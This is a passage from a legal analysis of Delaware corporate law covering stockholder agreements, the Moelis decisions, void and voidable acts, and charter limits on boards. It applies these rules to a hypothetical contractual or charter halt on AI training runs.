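
Cook read the exemption broadly. Earlier Delaware decisions had held that an ordinary contract clause choosing a court did not cover claims for breach of fiduciary duty, because those duties exist whether or not there is a contract. Cook held that section 122(18) had displaced those decisions for stockholder agreements, so Masimo's fiduciary claims had to go to California along with the dispute over Kiani's payment.

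Masimo could argue for a narrower reading because the synopsis describes the exemption as covering claims "under the contracts". Cook replied that the phrase does not appear in the statute, and that a synopsis cannot change clear statutory words. Cook also relied on the legislature's explanation of a 2025 amendment to section 115, covered in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Recent Developments in Delaware Law* (2026). The explanation confirmed that a stockholder can agree in writing to a court outside Delaware.

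Arbitration could be attractive for the halt if the parties can appoint an arbitrator quickly, since a training run may finish before a court case does. But arbitration is often private, so the public might never hear about the dispute if the developer tried to train despite an adverse finding.

### The duties that directors keep

Section 122(18) gives the company the power to make a promise, but the directors must still decide whether making it is right for the company. According to the synopsis, their fiduciary duties apply both when they decide whether to sign a contract and when they decide whether to perform or breach it.

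When they sign, the developer's directors should be able to explain how the halt helps the company. It might reduce the risk of lawsuits or reassure customers who worry about dangerous models. A director who also works for the trust has a conflict of interest and should probably leave the decision to the others. If the board agrees to the halt just after a hostile bidder appears, a court may suspect that the board's real purpose is to deter the bidder, and review the decision more strictly.

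The duties may be harder to satisfy when the halt starts to cost money. Suppose an adverse finding stands, a $1 billion run is ready to start, and a rival is about to release a better model. The directors have to weigh the effects of keeping the promise against those of breaking it, including legal costs and loss of trust. They might honestly conclude that the company should break it. The section does not forbid that decision or excuse the company from its consequences under the contract.

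The trust also has reason to care how the board reaches its decisions, because a court can set a contract aside if the other party knowingly helped the directors breach their duties. According to the synopsis, even a claim for damages may be open to challenge if making or performing the contract breached those duties. The trust would be safer if independent directors with their own advisers had negotiated the terms.

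This brings the law on stockholder contracts close to the approach in *Sample v. Morgan*, which is clearly better for the trust. An investor could no longer defeat the halt just by showing that it restricts the board, and would need evidence of what the directors knew and why they acted. But because the outcome depends on the facts, the "bright-line" rule provides less certainty than it first appears to.

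### The dispute over the law

Laster issued the Moelis ruling on 23 February 2024. The state bar's corporate law council sent its proposal to members on 28 March, and they approved it on 8 April. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents investors, reports that Senator Bryan Townsend introduced the bill on 23 May. Both chambers passed it in mid-June, less than four months after the ruling.

Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, objected to how quickly the proposal was moving. In *Proposed DGCL Amendments*, McCormick (2024) noted that lawyers and legislators had spent sixteen months on the response to *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 decision that alarmed directors by holding a board grossly negligent. She added that the council had never before targeted a Court of Chancery decision, let alone one in a case still before the trial court. She took no position on the proposal's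 content and thought some legislation was appropriate. But she rejected the idea that common practice was enough to justify the proposal, writing that this concern "lacks normative force".

Supporters of section 122(18) thought companies could not wait for the courts. Hamermesh, in *Letter in support of the proposed amendments to § 122 DGCL*, argued that the Moelis ruling had cast doubt on agreements that investors had relied on for years. He cited a study that found similar provisions in 15% of recent initial public offerings, and noted that they also appear in standard venture capital documents. If courts had to review each agreement, companies might face a year or more of uncertainty.

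Hamermesh also argued that the bill changed less than its critics feared, since a charter could already contain all of these terms. Many public companies have "blank check" preferred stock, whose terms the board can set without another stockholder vote, so their boards can already create a golden share.

More than fifty law professors opposed the bill. Their joint letter, *Letter in Opposition to the Proposed Amendment to the DGCL* (Sanga, Rauterberg and Talley, 2024), called the Moelis agreement far from typical and urged the legislature to let the Delaware Supreme Court rule first. The professors objected mainly that boards could sign away their powers without asking the stockholders, who had invested on the understanding that the board would be in charge. They also objected to letting companies move fiduciary claims out of Delaware's courts. Bebchuk (2024), one of the signatories, warned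 separately that companies could use stockholder agreements to opt out of the governance arrangements in their charters.

The two sides' claims about market practice are compatible, because many companies may give an investor a few vetoes even if hardly any give one person eighteen. Hamermesh's point about blank check stock answers the complaint about stockholder votes well, at least for companies whose stockholders have already authorised such stock. The point is less convincing on publicity, because section 122(18), unlike the charter route, does not require anyone to file the terms with the state.

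The professors' concern also applies to a training halt. The outside investors are the developer's largest group of stockholders, yet the board could agree to the halt without consulting them. People who favour a halt might be happy with that, but the board could also promise a large new investor never to pause training without the investor's consent. The safety trust would have no vote on that promise either.

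The Supreme Court took almost two years to rule and left the section 141(a) question open. It might have approached the appeal differently if the legislature had not acted. Even so, the delay supports Hamermesh's argument that companies could not count on a prompt answer from the courts. It does not answer the professors' objection that stockholders should have a say before a board gives away its powers.

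## The 2026 reversal and the difference between void and voidable limits

The Delaware Supreme Court decided the Moelis appeal on 20 January 2026 without settling whether the agreement was valid. Writing for the court in *Moelis & Company v. West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, Traynor (2026) held that the pension fund had sued too late. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the court did not rule on the company's arguments that the fund lacked standing or had sued too early.

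The fund's delay could matter only if the terms were voidable. A void act never has legal effect and nobody can cure it, so a delay in challenging it does not make it valid. A voidable act has effect until a court annuls it, and the company can defend it with laches, which bars claimants who delay unreasonably. Laster (2024) reasoned in the Court of Chancery's timing decision in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* that any term violating section 141(a) was void, which ruled out laches, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

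The distinction between void and voidable now matters most for contracts that section 122(18) does not cover. If a developer promises a training halt to an evaluator that owns no stock, a court may still find that the promise violates section 141(a). Whether the promise is void or voidable then determines how long an opponent has to challenge it and whether anyone can repair it.

### "No lawful means"

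Traynor began with the general law of contracts, under which not every illegal contract is void. Courts will not help with a contract whose subject offends public policy, such as the insurance policy in the fund's main precedent, *Price Dawe* (2011), which amounted to a stranger's bet on someone else's life. But a contract that only breaks a regulatory rule is often voidable rather than void.

For corporate acts, the court relied on *Nevins v. Bryan* (2005). The organisation in that case called a special meeting on two days' notice when its bylaws required ten. The decisions made at the meeting were invalid but only voidable, because the same people could have made them lawfully with proper notice.

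The court drew a general test from this. A term is void only if the challenger shows that there are "no lawful means" by which the company could reach the arrangement it wanted. The court therefore looks at the arrangement and disregards the choice of document. If the company could have put the same limits in its charter, putting them in a contract instead makes them voidable at most.

Laster had already written that Ken Moelis could have gotten most of what he wanted through the charter. In August 2025 the justices asked both sides which of the disputed terms the company could have adopted another way. The company answered that the charter could have contained all of them. The fund replied that the terms might work unfairly in some circumstances. It had the burden of proof, and it lost the point because it identified no mandatory rule that would have kept the terms out of a charter.

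That is a fairly thin basis for such an important rule. Traynor noted that both sides had barely discussed the issue in the Court of Chancery. A later challenger might also find a mandatory rule that the fund missed. But in the Goosehead settlement opinion of June 2026, Laster treated the decision as a holding that each of the terms could lawfully appear in a charter.

The fund had pointed out that the company could not change its contract without Ken Moelis's consent, whereas a company can always amend its charter. Traynor did not discuss this difference. Laster inferred that the charter version only has to be close to the contract, because a charter can achieve nearly the same result by requiring a particular stockholder's consent to amendments.

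A contractual halt would probably be voidable under this test, because the developer could have written the same clause into its charter. To show that the halt is void, an opponent would have to identify a mandatory rule against such a charter clause.

Section 122(18) would have given the court a simpler route. The legislature had authorised this type of contract, which suggests that it did not consider such contracts contrary to public policy. But the 2024 act excluded lawsuits already under way. Its synopsis also presented the section as a departure from the Moelis ruling, which made it hard to treat the section as a clarification of existing law. Traynor called the situation "a curious circumstance" and concluded that the court had to ignore the policy behind the act.

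### When the three years began

Laches applies when the claimant knew of the claim and delayed unreasonably, and the delay prejudiced the defendant. To judge the delay, Delaware courts usually borrow the time limit for a comparable legal claim, which in this case was three years. If the claim arose when the company signed the agreement in April 2014, the three years ended in April 2017, almost six years before the fund sued.

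The fund argued, and Laster had agreed, that the agreement violated section 141(a) every day it restricted the board. His opinion described three ways to date a claim. Most claims arise from a single act, even if its effects last for years. Some arise from a continuing wrong, and the time limit does not start until the wrong stops. Others arise from a series of acts, each with its own time limit. Laster thought either of the last two suited a continuing breach of a statute, and the fund was in time under both.

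The Supreme Court treated the signing as a single act, following *Kahn v. Seaboard* (1993). In that case, a company had signed a ten-year contract that allegedly favoured its controlling stockholder, and an investor sued four years later, arguing that the wrong was still going on. The Court of Chancery held that any wrong occurred when the company became bound, because the investor could have asked a court to cancel the contract immediately, and that later payments only carried out the contract.

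The facts of *Kerns v. Dukes* (2004) are closer to those of a training halt. A Delaware county created a sewer district in 1990 but did not start billing residents until 1995, and the residents sued in 1996. The Court of Chancery counted the time limit from 1990, although the residents had little financial reason to sue before the bills arrived. A halt can also go unused for years before it costs investors anything. Under this reasoning, the time limit runs from the day the developer signs, even if the first adverse finding comes much later.

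Neither of two exceptions to the time limit excused the fund's delay. Traynor accepted that a court may allow a late claim in unusual circumstances, for example if the claimant had been pursuing it in another court. The period can also pause while a claimant has no way of knowing about the problem. But the company's prospectus had described the agreement before the fund bought its shares, and the fund could have obtained complete relief in 2014.

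Laster had also found that the delay did not prejudice the company, because nobody disputed the facts and no evidence had gone missing. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume prejudice once the comparable time limit has passed. It reversed the timing decision and vacated the order that had implemented both of Laster's rulings. It also vacated a $6 million legal fee award, because the fund's victory no longer provided the benefits on which the award depended.

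#### Does the time limit protect illegal contracts?

Laster had warned in 2024 that a three-year limit would let companies break the law permanently if they avoided a lawsuit for long enough. Investors often overlook legal defects, and he suspected that a 2021 law review article had prompted the fund's suit. Defects would be even easier to miss in private companies, which lawyers cannot monitor through public filings.

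He imagined companies that barred stockholders from inspecting records or held stockholder meetings only every five years. As he described them, these terms would break mandatory rules even in a charter, so under the new test they would presumably remain void and open to attack at any time. His hardest example was a contract that made the elected board purely advisory and left management to the founder. Section 141(a) lets a charter give the board's powers to someone else, so that arrangement might be only voidable, and investors could lose the chance to attack it on its face after three years.

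Traynor answered that investors can still sue within the three years and can challenge particular uses of the contract afterwards. This is reasonable when a company discloses its contracts. But even then, the decision will make facial challenges harder to bring in practice, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Is Time-Barred* (2026) predicts.

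### Older cases under the new test

The Goosehead litigation showed one practical benefit of the change. Goosehead's founders and other early owners had contractual vetoes like those in Wagner. A stockholder sued in 2022 after the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer and the share price fell more than 21% in a day. The parties settled by narrowing the vetoes and letting the board override them when its fiduciary duties required it to.

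Laster had hesitated to approve the settlement because not even a court can validate a void term. Once the vetoes were voidable at most, he could approve it. The stockholder's lawyers had meanwhile cut their request for fees and expenses from $3.5 million to $950,000.

Laster named the new test "hypothetical legal significance", after the established Delaware doctrine of independent legal significance. Under the older doctrine, a company that properly uses one section of the DGCL does not have to satisfy another section that would lead to the same result. For example, a company could use a merger to eliminate unpaid preferred dividends even though it could not do so by amending its charter. Under the new test, an act done by the wrong method has provisional effect if a lawful method was available.

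Laster concluded that two important decisions would now come out differently:

- In *Triplex* (1930), a shoe company's charter authorised common shares without stating how many, as the law then required. The Delaware Supreme Court held the shares void and said that a later charter amendment could not rescue them.
- In *Waggoner* (1990), a chief executive guaranteed his company's debt in exchange for preferred stock with extra votes. The charter did not authorise the board to grant those votes, so the court held them void. It refused to consider his argument that the directors had induced him to rely on their promise.

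In both cases the company could have achieved the same result with a suitable charter provision. The chief executive in *Waggoner* could now raise his reliance argument, though it might still fail.

The status of an act that the charter expressly forbids is less clear. Traynor quoted an earlier definition that counts acts "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" as void. Yet a company can usually amend its charter to remove a prohibition, and Laster relied on that possibility when he reconsidered *Waggoner*. The charter in *Waggoner* was silent, so the two positions do not directly conflict. But if the developer's charter banned contracts that restrict training, the evaluator could not safely assume that its halt was merely voidable.

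Laster also doubted that the older section 141(a) decisions remain good law on voidness. *Abercrombie* never uses the word "void", and Moelis's lawyers argued that it had treated the limits on directors as voidable. Laster disagreed because the judge in *Abercrombie* had relied on New York decisions that called similar contracts illegal and void, and had said that the plaintiffs could prove illegality even if they had behaved badly themselves. Laster's reading is more convincing, but it concerns only the consequence of a violation. The older cases may still help a court decide whether a contract violates section 141(a), since the Supreme Court left that question open.

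Laster welcomed the change because one void act can undermine every later act that depends on it. But he called *Nevins*, the precedent behind the change, "a weak foundation" for a general test. Members can waive a defect in the notice of a meeting, and the organisation in *Nevins* had broken a bylaw, not the DGCL.

The test may also help a training halt that stockholders adopt as a bylaw. Section 122(18) does not cover such a bylaw, but Laster read the Supreme Court's test as applying to any corporate act. However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis' Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* points out that the Supreme Court said in *Kellner* (2024) that an invalid bylaw is void from the beginning. The justices cited the same 1979 precedent in both cases, so they may have meant to preserve that rule.

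### Challenging the clause or its use

A facial challenge attacks a clause as written, while an as-applied challenge attacks a particular use of it. To decide an as-applied challenge, the court has to examine who used the clause, when and how. Moelis & Company conceded that its stockholders could still bring as-applied claims in the future, and the court agreed.

In May 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court limited that possibility in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner*. After giving up her facial challenges to BRP's vetoes, Ruby Wagner argued that she had also made as-applied claims. The court found that her complaint did not allege that anyone had used a veto. It added that she could not base an as-applied claim on signing the agreement, because her facial challenge rested on the same act and the same time limit applied.

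Wagner's lawyers could still receive a fee for any "modest benefit" from changes that BRP made after she sued. The court judged the merits of her complaint under the law in force when she filed it, before the Moelis decision.

The two courts' descriptions of facial challenges are hard to reconcile. Laster wrote in Goosehead that a voidable term is generally not open to a facial challenge, because the company may be able to defend or repair it and the facts usually matter. But Traynor wrote that agreements like Ken Moelis's are not immune from facial challenges within the time limit. The Supreme Court's statement controls, so the evaluator should expect an investor to be able to attack the whole halt during the first three years.

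An as-applied challenge to the halt would need a specific event. For example, the evaluator might admit it tested the wrong model but refuse to withdraw its finding, and the directors might keep training suspended without asking a court for help. An investor could then claim that the directors breached their duties, or that a court should not enforce the halt in those circumstances. The investor would have a much weaker case if the finding was sound and the directors had honestly decided to honour the contract.

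The wording of the halt could affect such a claim. If the contract requires the evaluator's consent to a training run, refusing consent clearly exercises the clause. A flat ban takes effect without anyone exercising a right, so the investor might have to base the claim on the directors' decision to comply.

### A defective halt on a timeline

Suppose the developer in the worked example promises the halt to the evaluator, which agrees in return to test each new model. A promise made only to the evaluator falls outside section 122(18). Assume also that the developer's charter does not prohibit the contract, but that a court would find that the contract conflicts with section 141(a).

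| Date | Event | Position of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer signs the contract and sends every stockholder a copy | The halt has provisional effect and the three years begin |
| 10 June 2028 | The evaluator issues an adverse finding | The developer must stop large training runs |
| 4 September 2028 | An investor could file a facial challenge | The claim is in time, and a court could annul the contract |
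| 15 May 2029 | The stockholders could vote to ratify the contract | Ratification would cure the conflict with section 141(a) |
| 1 March 2030 | The three years end | Courts will presume that later facial challenges are too late |
| 12 May 2031 | Another investor could file the same facial challenge | Laches would probably bar it |
| 20 November 2031 | The directors keep training suspended after the evaluator admits a serious error | An investor could challenge this decision as a new act |

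If the contract were void, the directors could treat it in June 2028 as if it had never existed. Because it is voidable, it stays in effect until a court annuls it, and they risk a breach if they carry on training before then.

An investor who sues that September has a real chance. The Supreme Court never approved such contracts, and a judge could still apply the reasoning of the 2024 merits ruling. The evaluator is therefore most vulnerable in the first three years, and an early adverse finding would give investors a strong reason to sue while they still can.

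Ratification could end that risk sooner. The founders and employees together have enough votes to approve the contract without the outside investors, and they may be more willing to do so before a finding has stopped an expensive run.

Investors who buy shares after the signing probably do not get a new three-year period to sue. The pension fund bought its Moelis shares seven months after the company signed, and the court still held that the claim had accrued in 2014. The contract's disclosure was important to that result. If the developer kept the contract secret until 2031, its stockholders could argue that the time limit had not run against them. The evaluator should therefore insist that the developer tell all its stockholders about the halt, and keep proof that it did.

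Amending the contract could restart the time for challenging it. Traynor distinguished the Politan case partly because Masimo had amended its chief executive's contract twice, possibly making the disputed term worse. If the developer and the evaluator substantially tighten the halt in 2029, an opponent could argue that the amendment was a new act with its own three-year limit for bringing a challenge. Small technical updates should be safer, but an evaluator that expects to revise the compute limit every year cannot be sure that the whole contract will be secure in March 2030.

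The developer might also want to get out of the contract. In *Moelis*, *Wagner* and *Goosehead*, the company defended its agreement against an investor. None of those decisions settled whether a company that stops honouring its own contract can cite section 141(a) when the other party sues, or whether laches would prevent it from doing so after three years. The evaluator could at least reply that it had tested the developer's models for years in reliance on the promise, an argument the chief executive in *Waggoner* could not use because his voting rights were void. The evaluator's case would be stronger if the stockholders had already ratified the contract.

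## How far a charter may limit the board

Whether a halt is enforceable depends partly on what a charter may lawfully contain, wherever the developer puts the halt. Under section 122(18) and the 2026 Moelis decision, courts judge a side contract partly by what a charter could contain, so if a charter could not contain a halt, a side contract imposing one would be open to challenge too.

None of the leading Delaware cases concerns a clause that stops AI training, so a lawyer has to build the argument from general rules. Suppose the developer's charter states that the company shall not start or continue a training run above the compute limit while an adverse finding stands. The argument that this clause is valid has four premises:

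1. Section 141(a) lets the charter override the board's general power to manage.
2. Section 102(b)(1) lets the charter limit the directors' powers.
3. A charter term fails only if it breaks a statute or a settled public policy.
4. No statute or settled public policy requires a company to keep training.

### The charter's authority over directors

The first premise comes almost directly from the text of section 141(a), and the Delaware Supreme Court applied it in *Lehrman v. Cohen* (Herrmann, 1966), a dispute at Giant Food, which two families controlled equally. Each family's class of stock elected two of the four directors. According to Pfotenhauer's summary, the company created a fifth directorship to avoid deadlock. The arrangement used stock that could vote but had no financial rights beyond repayment of its par value.

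One of the Lehrmans argued that this unlawfully delegated the directors' duties. The court agreed that directors may not give away their duty to manage the company. But it saw no conflict here, because the stockholders themselves had made any delegation through the charter.

*Lehrman* is good authority that a charter can change who manages a company, but weaker authority for a halt. The court referred to the delegation of duty, "if any", so it did not have to find that one had occurred. The fifth director also sat on the board and owed the same duties as the other four, so the court had no reason to ask whether a charter can deny everyone the power to make a decision.

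Section 102(b)(1) addresses that point more directly, because it allows provisions "limiting" the directors' powers as well as those reassigning them. In *Salzberg* (2020), which upheld charter terms sending certain securities claims to federal court, the Delaware Supreme Court called the section "broadly enabling". In *Manti* (2021), it added that a charter can contain "virtually any provision that is related to the corporation's governance", as long as the provision is not contrary to Delaware law. *Manti* was about a stockholder contract, so the remark on charters was not essential to the result.

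An objection that a training halt concerns operations rather than "governance" would probably fail. Section 102(b)(1) begins by permitting provisions "for the management of the business", and deciding which models to train is part of managing an AI business.

Section 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code may be a second source of authority. It allows a company to adopt the purpose of engaging in any lawful activity, "except for express limitations, if any", so a charter can confine a company to making shoes, for example. The developer could write its halt as such a limitation, excluding large training runs from the company's purposes while a finding stands.

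The purpose route has some risk because a halt restricts how the developer conducts its existing business and might not exclude a whole line of business. The developer can cite both sections in the clause, but section 102(b)(1) is the safer one to rely on.

### The Sterling test

Section 102(b)(1) excludes charter terms that are contrary to the laws of Delaware. In *Sterling v. Mayflower Hotel* (1952), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a reading of that phrase broad enough to cover every judge-made rule. Under that reading, a charter could change very little.

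FindLaw's *Jones Apparel*, an article by the lawyers Reilly and Williams, recounts the dispute over Mayflower's charter, which allowed directors with a personal interest in a transaction to count towards the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid board meeting. Minority stockholders argued that this contradicted the common law. The court ruled that a charter may depart from the common law unless it would "transgress a statutory enactment" or a public policy that is settled by the common law or implicit in the DGCL itself. It upheld both the quorum clause and the validity of the board meeting that had approved a merger.

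In *Corporations*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, Callison stated the holding cautiously, saying it applied at least where the stockholders also had to approve the board's action. Later courts did not limit the test to that situation. In 2004 the Court of Chancery used it to decide whether a charter could remove a power that a statute gives the board.

The case arose when Jones Apparel, a clothing company, offered $20 a share for Maxwell Shoe and Maxwell's directors rejected the offer. Jones then asked Maxwell's stockholders to remove the directors by written consent, without a meeting. Only people who held shares on a "record date" could take part. Maxwell's charter set that date as the day the first signed consent reached the company. The directors ignored the clause and chose 25 March, before any consent had arrived. They relied on section 213(b) of the DGCL, which says the board may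 fix the record date.

In *Jones Apparel Group, Inc. v. Maxwell Shoe Company, Inc*, Strine (2004) upheld the charter clause, so the record date was 21 April, when Jones delivered its first consent. He applied *Sterling* in two steps. A court first uses the ordinary rules of statutory interpretation to decide whether the charter term violates a statute. If the answer is unclear, the court considers the policies behind the statute and the common law, and strikes down the term only if it conflicts with a mandatory rule.

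Strine's decision and the earlier ones he discussed give some idea of which rules are mandatory:

| Case | Charter term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Sterling* (1952) | Directors with a personal interest count towards the quorum | Valid |
| *Loew's Theatres* (1968) | Only holders of 25% of the stock may inspect company records | Invalid |
| *Stroud* (1990) | Issuing shares requires approval by 75% of the stockholder vote | Valid |
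| *Rohe* (2000) | No required annual meeting, and three-year terms for directors on a board without staggered terms | Invalid |
| *Jones Apparel* (2004) | A fixed rule sets the record date, and the board has no say | Valid |

The two invalid terms made it harder for stockholders to monitor or replace their directors. The valid ones changed how the company made decisions without affecting stockholders' ability to do either. Five cases are too few to prove a general rule, but the pattern gives some support to the validity of a halt, since stockholders can still inspect records and vote out directors while training is suspended.

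Maxwell had argued for a stricter test. It pointed to 48 sections of the DGCL that expressly let the charter vary a statutory rule, often with words such as "unless otherwise provided in the certificate of incorporation". Section 213(b) has no such words, so in Maxwell's view no charter could change it. Strine replied that this reading would leave section 102(b)(1) with no effect. He thought the express words instead showed that a company could change those rules only in its charter, not its bylaws.

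A halt written into the charter would have a good chance of being upheld even under Maxwell's test. No section of the DGCL specifically gives the board power over training runs. That power comes from the general grant in section 141(a), which expressly lets the charter provide otherwise.

### Is there a duty to keep training?

An investor who wants to overturn the halt has to identify a rule it breaks. The DGCL regulates matters such as elections, share issues and mergers, but not what a company builds or when.

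The investor might instead argue from fiduciary duty that a clause making directors abandon a profitable training run contradicts Delaware's settled policy that directors must serve the company and its stockholders. But fiduciary duties govern how directors use the powers they have. If a charter limits a company to making shoes, its directors do not breach their duties by staying out of the computer business, even if computers would be more profitable. The argument would be even harder to make at a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against other interests.

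The 2026 Moelis decision also supports letting a charter limit the board. According to Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, the Supreme Court accepted that a charter could have contained the challenged terms, which included Ken Moelis's veto over large new lines of business. If a charter can let one person block a new business for any reason, it should presumably be able to block one kind of training for a stated reason.

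The fourth premise is therefore strong for the plain clause, but careless additions could weaken it. For example, a developer worried that investors will elect new directors to end the halt might add that the current directors stay in office until the evaluator withdraws its finding. If the finding stood for two years, the company might miss an annual election, and *Rohe* would become a serious problem. A clause that kept the evaluator's reports from all but the largest stockholders would invite comparison with *Loew's Theatres*.

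### Powers that may belong to the board alone

Strine warned that his decision did not mean a charter could remove every board power. He left open whether a charter could take away the board's statutory power to approve a merger or a charter amendment. He said only that such clauses would intrude far more seriously on "core director duties" than Maxwell's record-date rule did.

Lawyers took the warning seriously. In 2009 the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger advised Boeing on a stockholder proposal that would have barred the board from calling a special stockholder meeting without the support of 10% of the stockholders. The firm concluded that even a charter amendment could not impose this limit, because the limit affected a core power of the board. Laster noted in the 2024 Moelis ruling that some limits on the board might be invalid even in a charter.

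Whether a halt affects a core power depends on what "core" means. If it means whatever matters most to the company, an AI developer's training decisions surely qualify. The investor could quote *Quickturn* on the importance of the subject. But the limit in *Quickturn* was not in the charter, and the court stressed that section 141(a) required such limits to be in the charter.

A narrower meaning fits Strine's examples better. The DGCL specifically requires the board to act on mergers and charter amendments before the stockholders vote. Directors screen those proposals for the stockholders, and a charter that removed that screening would change a procedure the legislature designed. The DGCL has no comparable procedure for training a model.

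The broad meaning would also make section 141(a) rather pointless, because a charter could override the board only on minor matters. A purpose clause that limits a company to the shoe business takes far more important decisions away from the board than a temporary halt does.

The core-duties objection is thus weak against a ban on training, but it could be stronger against provisions meant to protect the ban. For example, the developer might want to forbid any merger with a company that trains above the compute limit. That would restrict the board's role in approving mergers, and Strine left open whether a charter may do so. The developer should put such a restriction in a separate clause, so that a court could strike it down without affecting the halt.

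### Must someone else take over the removed power?

Another objection starts from the second sentence of section 141(a), under which the board's powers and duties pass to whomever the charter names. Ernest Folk, a law professor who led the 1967 revision of the DGCL, wrote in 1970 that anyone who received the board's authority would seemingly also take on its liabilities. In 2008 the Delaware practitioners Frederick Alexander and James Honaker went further, arguing that a charter can limit the board's power only by giving that power to substitute fiduciaries, who accept the duties that come with it.

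The difference between these two views is crucial for a flat prohibition, under which nobody may train while the halt applies. Folk's comment is about people who receive power, so his concern doesn't apply if nobody receives it and there is nobody to hold liable. On Alexander and Honaker's view, the clause is invalid because it takes a power from the directors without giving it to a substitute fiduciary.

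So a flat prohibition does not avoid their objection, and the developer has to show that they are wrong. It has a good precedent. Alexander and Honaker were among Maxwell's lawyers in *Jones Apparel*, where Maxwell made essentially the same argument four years before their article. Strine rejected it for several reasons:

- Section 141(a) says that others exercise the board's powers only "to such extent" as the charter provides, which suggests that a charter can eliminate some of those powers.
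- Folk's later commentary referred to charters "restricting board powers" as well as charters that gave managerial functions to someone else.
- Maxwell's position led to odd results. It conceded that a charter could let the founder's "stupid nephew" set the record date if he accepted fiduciary duties. It also conceded that a charter could require a 75% stockholder vote before the board used a power. Yet it denied that a charter could simply adopt a sensible fixed rule.

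Strine's reading is more persuasive. Alexander and Honaker's view has some appeal for powers that someone must use. For instance, a company could not function properly if no one could ever approve its accounts. But a company can function without starting a particular training run. The developer's directors could still sell its existing models, fund safety research or rent out its idle computers.

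*Jones Apparel* may be a closer precedent for a flat halt than the 2026 Moelis decision. Ken Moelis could lift any of his vetoes by consenting, so the board's power was conditional, whereas Maxwell's charter removed the board's choice altogether. The court rejected Maxwell's argument that this difference should matter.

The precedent is only a trial court decision about a procedural rule, and Maxwell's charter copied a default rule that the DGCL supplied for cases in which the board set no date. The DGCL has no default rule for dangerous AI models. An investor could argue that Strine upheld a choice between two statutory options and did not approve taking a major business decision away from the board.

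### Outsiders with a veto

Law professor Zachary Gubler raises a different objection in *The "Section 122 Revolution" and What to Do About It*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He imagines a board that creates a committee of one director and gives her a veto over everything the full board decides, then asks whether the company could give the same veto to a stockholder who is not a director. Gubler thinks the best reading of Delaware law before section 122(18) was that the company could not, by contract or even in its charter.

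The first of Gubler's two reasons is his "perpetual entity" model, in which the law creates corporations to invest capital for the long term. The board is independent of every group with a stake in the company, and its duties run to an imaginary stockholder who will hold the shares forever. He argues that this explains why directors owe duties to the company as a whole, and why stockholders who sue on the company's behalf don't receive the money themselves. Under this model, a term that turns the board away from long-term investment would be invalid even in the charter. A Court of Chancery judge endorsed the model in 2024 as the traditional Delaware view.

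His other reason concerns enforcement. Delaware judges explain in detail how directors should behave, but they seldom make them pay damages. Gubler thinks the system still works because directors care about their reputations, or because they accept the rules as part of the job. An outsider with a veto may have neither motive. He therefore proposes that Delaware limit agreements like Ken Moelis's to directors and controlling stockholders.

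A flat prohibition avoids the second concern because no outsider makes business decisions, so it doesn't matter how well an outsider would respond to judicial criticism. The first concern is harder to dismiss. A halt might protect the company's long-term value by preventing a ruinous disaster. But it also prevents the directors from deciding what the long term requires, and they might have good reasons to think a pause would let a less careful rival take over the market.

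Even so, the perpetual entity model is a theory about why Delaware law is the way it is. It cannot easily override section 141(a), which lets a charter limit the board and does not mention long-term investment. Gubler also wrote before the 2026 decision, which treated Ken Moelis's vetoes as lawful charter terms. The decision does not completely refute Gubler, because Moelis was the company's chairman and a large stockholder, and Gubler considered Moelis's case less troubling than a veto held by a true outsider.

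The safety trust, with 1% of the shares and no seat on the board, would be much closer to Steve. How far these objections apply depends on how much judgment the clause gives to someone outside the board:

| Charter clause | Who exercises judgment | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No run above the compute limit | Nobody | Alexander and Honaker's |
| No such run while a model exceeds a stated score on a named test | The tester, within narrow limits | Mainly Alexander and Honaker's |
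| No such run while the evaluator's adverse finding stands | The evaluator, especially on whether safeguards are adequate | Alexander and Honaker's, and weaker versions of Folk's and Gubler's |
| No such run without the trust's consent | The trust, for each run | Folk's and Gubler's |

The worked example uses the third clause, and its prohibition is not absolute because the evaluator decides when the halt begins and ends. The developer can argue that reporting on a model's dangers is different from managing a company, and that section 102(d) already lets charter terms depend on an outsider's determination. That argument would be stronger if the charter stated what the evaluator must test and what counts as an adequate safeguard.

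Folk's objection may be more of a burden on the trust than a threat to validity. If the trust had to act as a fiduciary when it refused consent, it would owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, including investors who wanted training to continue. It could no longer refuse merely because a training run endangered the public, but would also have to explain why refusing was right for the company.

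### What Laster inferred from the Supreme Court's decision

The Goosehead opinion of June 2026 would remove most of these difficulties. To approve the settlement, Laster had to ask whether a charter could have contained Goosehead's contractual vetoes. He drew several lessons about charter terms from the Supreme Court's treatment of the Moelis agreement.

**Courts need not consider the vetoes together.** Laster judged them as a group in 2024, but the Supreme Court agreed with the company that "each" of the challenged terms could have been in the charter, and did not discuss their combined effect. This would mean that a court should not find the developer's halt invalid merely because the charter also limits the board's power to borrow or issue shares.

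A charter may also control the board in detail. The Moelis vetoes extended to matters as small as changing the fiscal year, and the Supreme Court did not object, although the pension fund had argued that a charter could regulate only major corporate actions and could not invade the board's deliberations. A halt could therefore specify technical details, such as how to count the compute in a run that the developer splits between several data centres.

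Laster also inferred that a charter can limit any of the board's core powers. The fund had relied on *Jones Apparel* to argue that some core powers cannot be limited this way, and on Folk, Alexander and Honaker to argue that anyone who received a core power must also accept fiduciary duties. The Supreme Court adopted neither argument. If Laster is right, the trust could hold a charter veto over training without becoming a fiduciary because of it.

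The fourth lesson is about the order of approvals. Some transactions must begin with the board, so it was unclear whether a charter could require a stockholder's consent before the board considered them. Laster read the 2026 decision as allowing that too. This matters little for training runs, because the DGCL sets no order for approving them, but it could matter if the trust wanted a right to approve mergers before the board considered them.

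#### Changing the directors' duties

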